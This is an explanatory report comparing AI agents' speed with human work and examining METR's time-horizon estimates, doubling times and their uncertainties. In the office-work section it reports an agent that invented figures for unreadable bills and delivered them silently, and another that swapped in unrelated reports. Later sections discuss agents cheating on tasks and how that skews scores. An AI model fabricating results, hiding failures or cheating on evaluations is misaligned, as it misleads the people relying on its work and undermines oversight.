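GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR re-tested them. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, which means $3,300 spent on it bought about the same improvement (roughly 1.3%) as $3,300 of human work. These amounts are small compared with the $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest.

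The estimates change a great deal with the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models swap places in the first row. METR considers the ranking roughly stable but the dollar amounts much less stable. The horizons also include some work that the contest would not accept. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth merging. Some of the rejected changes were tuned so closely to the test's target that they would be useless elsewhere.

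Two features of the trial may have made the agents look worse than they were. The starting record already included at least one improvement made by an AI, so some of the easy gains had already been made. METR also thinks its setup led the agents to run experiments inefficiently, although it doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much. The trial did not test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone. It also did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which The Decoder lists as newer models. If an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the agent will have no expenditure horizon. Researchers could still compare what each side spends to reach a given score.

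## What the published timings show

Published ratios of agent time to human time range from about 70, for agents that struggled with image-editing and office software, to about 0.01, for a model that produced professional documents. Much of this variation corresponds to the kind of work. Agents usually took longer than people when they had to operate an application through its screen, and less time when they could search, read text or write code. But the studies also timed different kinds of people, and some included runs in which the agent failed. The newest models they tested date from spring 2026, so agents released since then may be faster.

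### Operating a screen

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on 2,910 very small browser tasks, each built around one control, such as a slider, a date picker or a table with filters. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the invoices to late payments in euros and click that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state of the page, so an agent that picks the right filters but never applies them fails.

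One person did every job twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording. The average was 4.8 seconds and 2.7 actions. The agents had a limit of 20 steps, and the researchers tested six of the seven models in four setups:

- The agent saw only a screenshot and had to give coordinates for each click.
- It also received an accessibility tree and could name the element it wanted.
- It saw numbers drawn over the controls and could pick one.
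- It ran in the separate Browser Use harness, which supplies more information about the page and allows up to four actions per step.

For each combination, Guan and colleagues compared the agent's average time on the jobs it solved with the person's average on the same jobs. Five of the results show the range:

| Model and setup | Jobs solved | Person | Agent | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
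| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accessibility tree | 77.7% | 4.1 s | 14.5 s | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, numbered controls | 74.7% | 3.9 s | 14.2 s | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, screenshot only | 83.8% | 4.2 s | 23.0 s | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser Use | 95.2% | 4.6 s | 32.6 s | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, screenshot only | 48.9% | 3.3 s | 71.8 s | 21.5 |

According to the abstract, even the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as the person. That setup took the fewest seconds, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a slightly lower ratio because the jobs it solved took the person a little longer. The most reliable agent, Gemini 3 Flash in Browser Use, took about seven times as long as the person.

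The times are less stable than their decimal places imply. When the researchers repeated some of the runs on a sample of 278 jobs, the average duration shifted by up to 11 seconds, while the average number of actions changed by at most 0.4, so they base their conclusions about efficiency on actions. Two more people did the same 278 jobs, and the number of actions typically differed by only about 5% between people. The agents needed 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people on the jobs they solved.

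Extra actions explain only part of the delay. GPT-5.4 mini, working from screenshots, needed 1.27 times as many actions as people did on the sample but took 3.9 times as long on the full set, so each action took roughly three times as long as a person's. GPT-5 mini needed 3.02 times as many actions and took 21.5 times as long, or about seven times as long per action. The per-action figures are rough because the counts and the times come from different sets of jobs.

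The comparison also leaves out the jobs that agents failed. On average, agents solved 24% of the jobs that involved resizing a table column and 38% of those that involved dragging the divider between two panes, although a person needs one or two actions for either. UI-TARS, a small model that solved 12.6% of the jobs, has an unremarkable ratio of 6.5, but the jobs it solved took the person an average of 2.4 seconds, half the mean for all jobs. On a separate set of 912 harder jobs, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 65.4% from screenshots and took 9.5 times as long as the person.

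*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes failed attempts in the agents' times. Its 113 tasks use LibreOffice, GIMP, the charting program Tableau and MiniWord, a text editor the researchers designed with unfamiliar icons and layouts. The human experts had practised the tasks beforehand and averaged between 11 and 48 seconds, depending on the group of tasks. Five existing agents averaged between 83 seconds and 21 minutes.

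Liu and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 50 times the experts' time, but dividing the agents' times by the experts' for each group gives a wider range of about 3 to 71. None of the five agents completed more than 10% of the tasks in any group, so their times mainly measure how long a failing agent keeps trying before it gives up or reaches the 30-step limit. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio depends on that limit.

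The same study presents a new agent that explores each application in advance, saving the procedures that work and recording the functions it repeatedly failed to use. One version averaged 28 to 41 seconds per task, 0.9 to 3.5 times the experts' time, and completed 25% to 37% of the tasks. On MiniWord, it averaged 41 seconds, compared with 48 for the experts.

Most of that speed came from stopping early. The agent checks each request against its recorded failures and gives up at once if it finds a match. Without this check, its averages rose to between 61 and 91 seconds. Refusing early saves the user some waiting. But the agent's average on MiniWord includes the 63% of tasks it did not complete, so it does not show that the agent edits text faster than an expert. The average also excludes the time the agent spent exploring.

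A third study, *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the automation company UiPath, timed people but only counted steps for agents. It used 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date, and 90 complex ones, such as copying records into a form or working in imitations of Salesforce and SAP. People who had never used the applications averaged 10.7 seconds on the simple tasks and 149.2 on the complex ones, with success rates of 97.9% and 61.2%. Five agents succeeded on 67% to 85% of the simple tasks and 9% to 19% of the complex ones. Overall, they took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

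That ratio compares the number of steps, not the time they took. People took about 1.9 seconds per step on the simple tasks. The agent that used the fewest steps still took 1.5 times as many as people did, so it would have had to finish each step in about 1.3 seconds to match their time. Agent S2, a 2025 desktop agent, needed more than 48 seconds per step on its remote-login task.

### Searching the web and long documents

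Agents are faster than humans when the task is to find and combine information. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 long search tasks on the live web. In one, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture that meet a list of requirements and fit a budget. The researchers used yes-or-no checks, 34 per task on average, to score whether each answer was correct and whether the cited pages supported it. They combined the results into one score, so an answer could earn partial credit for finding three of the five pieces.

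Seven people did 30 randomly selected tasks, three to a task, and averaged 18 minutes per task. OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the ten systems tested, averaged 8.4 minutes, or 0.47 times the human average. It reached 50% to 70% of human performance. It also beat people on some tasks that required exhaustive search, which the researchers attribute to human fatigue and limited memory.

If someone needs three minutes to check the sources and has to redo the whole search when the answer is wrong, delegating the search breaks even on elapsed time at a success rate of (8.4 + 3)/18, or 63%. Deep Research's success rate may well have been lower, since its score of 50% to 70% is relative to people who also made mistakes. The person's own working time breaks even at only 3/18, or 17%, so delegating could be worthwhile even if the answer arrives later.

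Newer models did better in a study of document search. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compares three people with agents on 30 questions about figures in the Treasury Bulletins, a US government publication on public finances. The people received the same instructions as the agents, knew the researchers were timing them, and had to finish each question in one sitting. The agents' results are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

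| Task and file format | Human accuracy | Agent accuracy | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages supplied, PDF | 51.1% | 71.1% | 0.28 |
| Right pages supplied, extracted text for agents | 51.1% | 72.2% | 0.11 |
| Whole collection, PDF | 34.6% | 50.0% | 0.49 |
| Whole collection, extracted text for agents | 34.6% | 56.7% | 0.11 |

People worked from PDFs throughout, so the PDF rows are the fairer comparison. With PDFs, having to find the right pages nearly tripled the agents' time and increased people's time by about 60%, but the agents still finished in half the time people took.

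These times include wrong answers by both the agents and the people. Dividing each time by the accuracy gives a rough time per correct answer, and on the whole collection with PDFs this lowers the ratio from 0.49 to 0.34 because the agents were also more accurate. However, people got only about a third of those questions right, and someone who works with Treasury figures every day might have done considerably better.

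### Booking and shopping

None of these studies had people and agents complete the same purchase, so there is no speed ratio for booking to compare with the others. The furniture task in *Mind2Web 2* ends with a list of items, and OSWorld's hotel and car-hire tasks end with search results. Company demonstrations and reviewers' trials could only provide anecdotes, because the time a single purchase takes depends too much on the site, the day and the person.

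*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for CowPilot, a system in which a person can step in while an agent works in the browser. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9 seconds. On free-form tasks, the averages were 71.7 and 13.8 seconds. The person therefore accounted for about 20% of the working time on standard tasks and 16% on free-form tasks.

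Despite this apparently large saving, participants gave a neutral average rating of 4.05 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without CowPilot. The study did not time people working alone, so we can't tell whether CowPilot saved them time. Someone who has to watch the agent for 93 seconds in case it goes wrong also can't do anything else during that time. Users were more satisfied with a later version that did not need constant watching.

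Studies have timed some parts of a booking. Newcomers in the UiPath study took an average of 15.3 seconds to use a date picker. They took about 130 seconds on tasks in an imitation of Concur, a travel and expenses system, and got half of them right. Those tasks included booking flights. In ComponentBench, agents solved 49% of the tasks that involved choosing a range of dates and times, which took the person an average of 10.5 actions. Agents are more likely to fail on longer forms. Guan and colleagues calculate that an agent with an 80% chance of handling each of five controls would get through all five about a third of the time, if the chances are independent.

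An AI agent from early 2026 would therefore probably have filled in the form more slowly than an experienced travel agent. But finding a suitable hotel can take much longer than booking it, and AI agents were faster at searching. Either could be faster overall, depending on whether the customer already knows which room they want.

### Office work and software

Wang and colleagues compared people and agents on a wider range of office work. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept 2,131 duties that people in 287 occupations do on a computer. They then chose five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They left out communication and decision-making because they were studying agents that work alone. They estimate that these five skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations.

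The study uses sixteen tasks to represent the work of 287 occupations. The tasks include matching invoices, checking attendance records, repairing a software setup and designing a company's landing page. Most came from an existing test built around a simulated software company, and the researchers wrote two more to cover writing and design. Sixteen tasks are too few to support a precise average across those occupations, though they can show how agents handle several kinds of work.

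For each task, the researchers used the online marketplace Upwork to hire three freelancers with relevant education and current experience. The freelancers could use any software they liked. About a quarter of their recordings involved AI tools, so the human times include some AI-assisted work.

A recording program logged the freelancers' clicks, keystrokes and screens. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and the open-source OpenHands, which ran once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4. ChatGPT Agent and Manus showed times only to the minute, so a recorded time could be wrong by up to 60 seconds, which is a fifth of a five-minute run.

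On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people, a ratio of 0.12, which makes the agents about 8.5 times as fast. The upper figure in Wang and colleagues' claim that agents work "88.3–96.6% faster" is the reduction in the number of actions. An agent can write an entire file in one action, while a person's typing is recorded in short phrases, so the drop in actions is weak evidence of speed.

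Agents had a much lower average success rate than people, 47.3% compared with 84.6%, as measured by programs that checked intermediate results as well as the finished work. The gap was widest in engineering, where people scored 91.7% and agents 25.0%, partly because some agents could not set up or reach the software they needed. In data analysis, agents made wrong calculations in 37.5% of cases, and the researchers consider these errors hard to detect.

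Some failures also looked like finished work, and a reader who trusted the results would have thought the agents very fast. One agent could not read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered them in a spreadsheet without telling anyone. Another could not extract figures from the company reports it was given, so it searched the web for other reports instead.

By a rough calculation, such failures could make delegation only 1.5 times as fast as human work, instead of 8.5 times. If a person redoes the failed 52.7% of the work and checking takes no time, delegation takes 0.12 + 0.53, or about 65% of the human time. This treats the success rate as the share of finished tasks, although it includes partial credit. Dividing the work more carefully can help. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not access the files. When a person collected them first,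 Manus produced a correct result, and Wang and colleagues report that working this way was 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

GDPval reports the most extreme ratio. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as skilled humans when only its running time was counted, but only 1.12 times as fast when checking and repeated work were included. The first figure is relevant to someone waiting for a draft, and the second is closer to what an employer would gain.

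METR's unpublished timings of completed software tasks also favour the agents.

### Why some agents are slower and others faster

The best-supported explanation is that agents work with code and text instead of a screen. Wang and colleagues found that agents used programs in 93.8% of their work, even for design, while people mostly used ordinary applications. The document study is the best-controlled test because only the file format changed. Across the whole collection, models answered the same questions 4.4 times as fast from extracted text as from PDFs.

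Extra text does not speed up every agent, though. In ComponentBench, the accessibility tree cut GPT-5 mini's average from 71.8 seconds to 32.1, but raised GPT-5.4's from 23.0 to 31.9. Browser Use was the slowest setup for five of the six models tested in all four setups, even though it allows several actions per step. In every setup, the agent still had to operate the page's controls. Code probably saves much more time when it replaces the whole sequence of actions, as when a short script fills a spreadsheet.

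The ratio of agent time to human time also falls as tasks get longer. It is at least 3.6 for tasks of a few seconds in ComponentBench, 0.47 for 18-minute searches and about 0.01 for GDPval's tasks, which experts estimated would take almost seven hours. But the shortest tasks were all screen tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of task length from the effect of how the agent worked.

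Comparisons within a single study help a little. In OSExpert, an agent called Agent S3 took 58 times as long as the experts on LibreOffice tasks that needed precise actions and 13 times as long on MiniWord tasks. The agent averaged almost the same time on both groups, 633 and 628 seconds, and failed nearly every task in each. The ratio fell because the experts took longer on MiniWord, so it is only weak evidence that agents are faster relative to experts on longer tasks.

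UI-CUBE is more informative, even without times for agents. People's time per step rose from 1.9 seconds on simple tasks to 3.6 on complex ones, and four of the five agents needed proportionally fewer extra steps on the complex tasks. If an agent's steps always took the same time, the ratio of its time to a person's would be between a third and just over half as large on complex tasks as on simple ones. But agents' steps often get slower as a run goes on, which could cancel much of that reduction.

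The studies also timed people with different amounts of practice. The ComponentBench annotator did each task twice and the OSExpert experts had practised, but Wang and colleagues' freelancers were new to their tasks. Practice may matter less for very small tasks. The ComponentBench annotator took about 1.8 seconds per action, almost the same as newcomers in the UiPath study took on simple tasks, although the two studies may not count actions in the same way.

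Reading time could have a larger effect. The instruction for the invoice table has 20 words and takes about five seconds to read. That is longer than the person needed for an average job. The annotator had already seen each instruction by the second attempt. Adding five seconds to every human time would lower the best ratio of agent to human time in ComponentBench from 3.6 to 1.6 and the worst from 21.5 to 8.7.

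Comparing the agents with experienced employees instead of freelancers could reverse the result for office work. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers on small repairs. If experienced employees had the same advantage over Wang and colleagues' freelancers, they would work at between 0.6 and 2.1 times the agents' speed. The 5-to-18 range comes from four coding jobs, so it is only a reason for caution about applying the agents' 8.5-fold speed advantage to a comparison with an expert in a familiar job.

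Poor quality does not explain why agents were faster. Wang and colleagues found almost the same time saving when they left out failed tasks, and the agents in the document study were more accurate than the people. Quality has more effect on how much time is saved after someone checks and repairs the work. In GDPval, including that step reduced the speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times.

The age of the model also matters. Using only screenshots, GPT-5 mini from 2025 averaged 71.8 seconds in ComponentBench, while GPT-5.4 mini from 2026 averaged 14.2 seconds and solved far more of the tasks. The researchers accessed the two models through different services, which may account for some of the difference. Still, another improvement of that size would make an agent faster than the person on these tasks, so the screen ratios could soon be out of date.

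None of these studies timed the same agent and the same people on one set of long tasks, first through the screen and then with code, so their timings cannot separate the effects of code and task length.

### The ratios by model

A ratio above 1 means that the agent was slower. UI-CUBE has no row because it gives no times for agents.

| Study and work | Model | Compared with | Speed ratio | Runs counted |
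|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abhyankar and colleagues, line spacing | OpenAI models, spring 2025 | Estimate for a person with basic computer experience | Above 24 | One task |
| Guan and colleagues, small browser jobs | GPT-5 mini, 2025 | One person, better of two attempts | 21.5 | Solved jobs |
| Guan and colleagues, small browser jobs | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2026 | One person, better of two attempts | 3.6 | Solved jobs |
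| Guan and colleagues, harder browser jobs | Opus 4.6, 2026 | Human reference recordings | 9.5 | Solved jobs |
| Liu and colleagues, desktop software | Five existing agents, 2025 | Practised experts | 3–71 | All runs, at most 10% successful |
| Liu and colleagues, desktop software | New agent on Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2025 | Practised experts | 0.9–3.5 | All runs, 25–37% successful |
| *Mind2Web 2*, web search | OpenAI Deep Research, 2025 | Seven participants | 0.47 | All answers |
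| *OfficeQA Pro*, PDFs | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 2026 | Three annotators | 0.28–0.49 | All answers |
| *OfficeQA Pro*, extracted text | The same three models | Three annotators using PDFs | 0.11 | All answers |
| Wang and colleagues, office work | GPT-4o, 2024; Claude Sonnet 4, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, 2025 | Freelancers, some using AI | 0.12 | Tasks both completed |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional tasks | GPT-5, 2025 | Experts' own estimates | 0.01 | Running time only |
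| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional tasks | GPT-5, 2025 | Experts' own estimates | 0.89 | With checking and repeated work |

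## Estimating a time horizon from human task times

METR estimates an agent's time horizon from how long each task takes skilled people and whether the agent completed it. A curve fitted to about a thousand successes and failures gives a single task length. This estimate does not depend on the agent's speed. An agent can draft a report in a hundredth of the time an expert needs and still fail at most jobs that take the expert a day.

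### From passes and failures to a curve

METR first uses a small development set of tasks to pick a harness for the model and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on a larger test set. METR's results page describes six independent runs per task, while METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as typical. Every run has a limit on time and tokens and ends in a pass or a failure. Reviewers then look for cheating, correct the scores where they find it, and check that the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

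METR next fits a logistic curve, a common S-shaped curve for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success and *t* is the task length in minutes. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles. The fitting program finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

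Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. A logarithmic scale suits a set of tasks in which the longest take thousands of times as long as the shortest.

To keep large groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR sorts its tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

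METR estimates the margin of error by *bootstrapping*. It draws new random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again to each sample. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the confidence interval. A wide interval means the estimate might have been quite different if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. The interval doesn't account for systematic errors in the human times or for the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work.

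### Reading off 50% and 80%

At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ *t*₅₀ = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so log₂ *t*₈₀ = (α − 1.386)/β. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the two horizons in doublings:

log₂(*t*₅₀/*t*₈₀) = 1.386/β

The gap therefore depends only on the slope. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.4 doublings, which gives a β of about 0.41 and an α of about 3.3. Putting other task lengths into the formula gives the rest of the curve:

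| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 25% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the success rate produces a large rise in the horizon. With this slope, an agent that passes half of all five-hour tasks would double its horizon to ten hours by passing 60% of them. Someone who mostly delegates five-hour jobs would then see the failure rate fall from 50% to 40%.

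The 80% and 50% horizons can also change by different amounts. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the same suite, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Taken literally, these figures mean that someone who could accept one failure in five would have gained almost nothing from the newer model.

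The shape of the curve may be responsible. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a formula with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If an agent starts passing more of the very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent has become no worse at short tasks. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but kept the simple one, partly because the 80% figure began as an afterthought and partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand. Across all the models, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the near-standstill between these two models may not mean much.

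Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to estimate. The same formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. To do so, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If a scoring error made one task in 50 impossible, a perfect agent would score only 98%.

We can also learn little from the two horizons about when agents fail during a task. Suppose an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of task length. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* would then be 2 to the power −*t*/*t*₅₀, where *t*₅₀ is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about 32% of *t*₅₀. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, far more than the estimated 27 minutes. Agents may make most of their fatal mistakes early in a task. But the risk could also be steady within each task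 if some short tasks are very hard for the agent and some long ones are easy, because mixing such tasks would also flatten the curve.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that these explanations can be distinguished by repeated runs of the same task but not by time-horizon curves. The paper re-analyses 41,629 runs on METR's older suite and 24,008 on the newer one. Its conclusions depend on several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

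### METR's estimates

The table gives 50% time horizons and their 95% confidence intervals for METR's original suite (Time Horizon 1.0) and its January 2026 revision (Time Horizon 1.1).

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version (2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 (2025) | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
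| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 109 min (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 122 min (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 173 min (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | – | About 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | – | At least 16 hours |
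| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | – | Three values, depending on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | About a work week, on the suite of November 2026 |

The values for 2025 and earlier date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, an adjustment that pulls fitted slopes towards zero. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An overly flat curve falls to 50% at too long a task length, so the mistake most affected the models with the longest horizons.

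METR also replaced the software that runs its tests, and compared five models on the old tasks with both versions. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. GPT-4o and o3 passed significantly more often with the old software, probably because its harness or prompts happened to suit them. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either version. All the changes were well within the confidence intervals, but they are a reason not to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20% or 30%.

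To calculate the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling, for example 131 days. Fithian points out that the horizon estimates do not use release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

| Models released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
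|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using 1.0 values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time depends more on the start date than on the task suite. On the newer suite, it is six and a half months if the series starts in 2019 and about three months if it starts in 2024.

METR's estimate of growth is faster on the newer suite because that suite gives old models shorter time horizons and recent models longer ones. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, a period of about 29 months, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the older suite and 5.9 times on the newer one. The implied doubling time for the same two models therefore drops from 6.2 months to 4.9.

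### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of results on 20 November 2026, under a title that also describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

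The evidence is too thin to conclude that progress has sped up from the earlier rate, which Newsroom America gives as one doubling every four months. The 3.6-month figure is second-hand, and Faisal gives neither an interval nor the release date of the first model in the calculation. It equals about 110 days, longer than METR's January figure for models since 2024 and shorter than its figure for models since 2023.

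The individual horizons don't settle the question either. The increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra in September is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. A true horizon of 5 hours would mean a doubling time of a little over two months, while 66 hours would mean no growth. The two results also come from different suites.

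The work-week figure covers tasks with checkable answers. It does not cover the new judgement tasks, on which models did badly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised by those failures and welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

A curve locates an agent's 50% point reliably only if the suite contains tasks on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had been released only two months earlier. Lee could not tell whether this was faster progress or a statistical accident.

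These estimates can change greatly with the result of a single task. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours and nothing longer, and an agent's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's. The agent's horizon is 68 hours if it passes seven of the ten and 171 hours if it passes eight. Both horizons are far longer than any task the agent attempted. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

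Adding long tasks narrows the interval. After METR doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval still spans about two doublings, or eight months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) could use only 96 of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 because its analysis required measured human times. METR counts a task as measured if at least one person completed it, so a task's length may be based on one contractor's unusually fast or slow attempt.

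Cheating has a larger effect as agents approach the top of the suite. METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different ways of scoring runs in which the agent cheated, and METR said the figures were not robust. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count the cheating runs as failures, 57% if they drop them, and 70% if they count them as successes. With Opus 4.5's slope, the corresponding time horizons are about 4, 13 and 34 hours.

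Counting cheating as failure makes most sense for someone who wants usable work. But it could understate what the agent can do, since an agent that found a shortcut may also have been able to do the task without it. Testers could check by removing the shortcut and rerunning the task.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* accepts that current horizons are noisy and easy to game, but argues that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets also support the case for exponential progress. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but much weaker support for a claim that the latest model's horizon is 12 hours rather than 6.

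### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this by replacing the straight line in the formula with a *spline*, a smooth curve. They required that longer tasks never be easier, and they used the same spline for all 26 AI systems to estimate a single conversion from human time to difficulty.

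Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small change in success rate can move the 50% horizon a lot in that range. For example, an agent that passes 50% of two-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks has a horizon of two minutes. If it improves by four percentage points at every length, its horizon jumps to 30 minutes. METR's chart would show a 15-fold gain, although the agent is only slightly more reliable.

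The researchers also fitted a more elaborate model, which gives each task its own difficulty and allows tasks in the same family to be similar. To test the models, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, and used it to predict the results in the fifth. Both of their models predicted better than METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, even though the comparison used an improved version of that method in which every AI system has the same slope.

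Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. In its March note, METR had considered it relatively unlikely that letting difficulty differ from human time would have so large an effect. The reanalysis changes horizons of several hours much less, because difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 minutes. The 80% horizons of agents in this group may be more affected. Those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at 25 and 27 minutes, are just inside the range where difficulty rises little with human time, so a slight change in success rate could change them substantially.

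The reanalysis also shows that repeating an agent's runs on the same task adds little information. In 83% of the sets of runs on a task, every run passed or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running the same task eight times is therefore much less informative than running eight different tasks, and METR could narrow its intervals more by adding tasks than by adding runs.

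The new models also give each AI system an ability score, which is not expressed in minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons, and are closer to them than the researchers' own improved horizons are. This supports METR's chart, but perhaps more as a general ranking of ability than as a literal measure of the task lengths an agent can handle.

A more general objection is that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts this with temperature, where each extra degree Celsius is the same increase. A straight line on METR's chart shows that task length grows exponentially, but not that ability does. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this problem.

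### When the human times are wrong

Errors in human times affect the curve differently depending on how they arise. If METR times one person on each task, some people will be unusually slow and others unusually fast, so the measured lengths vary more than the true ones. This *classical error* stretches the data along the time axis and makes the curve too flat. If an expert instead assigns four hours to several similar tasks whose true lengths vary around four hours, the result is *Berkson error*, which leaves the slope about right. METR's mixture of timed and estimated tasks probably contains both kinds of error.

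*Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives an example in which classical error increases the reciprocal of the slope, 1/β, by 5.8% or 10.9%, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons by the same percentage. If Opus 4.5's gap of 3.4 doublings were inflated by that much and its 50% horizon were right, its true 80% horizon would be 31 or 34 minutes instead of the estimated 27. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

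Systematic errors in human task times shift the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which is only 0.36 to 0.56 of a doubling, or about two months of progress at recent rates. The doubling time hardly changed, because making every task longer by the same percentage raises the whole trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The small change suggests that the correction was not quite uniform across task lengths.

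### Comparing agents with human reliability

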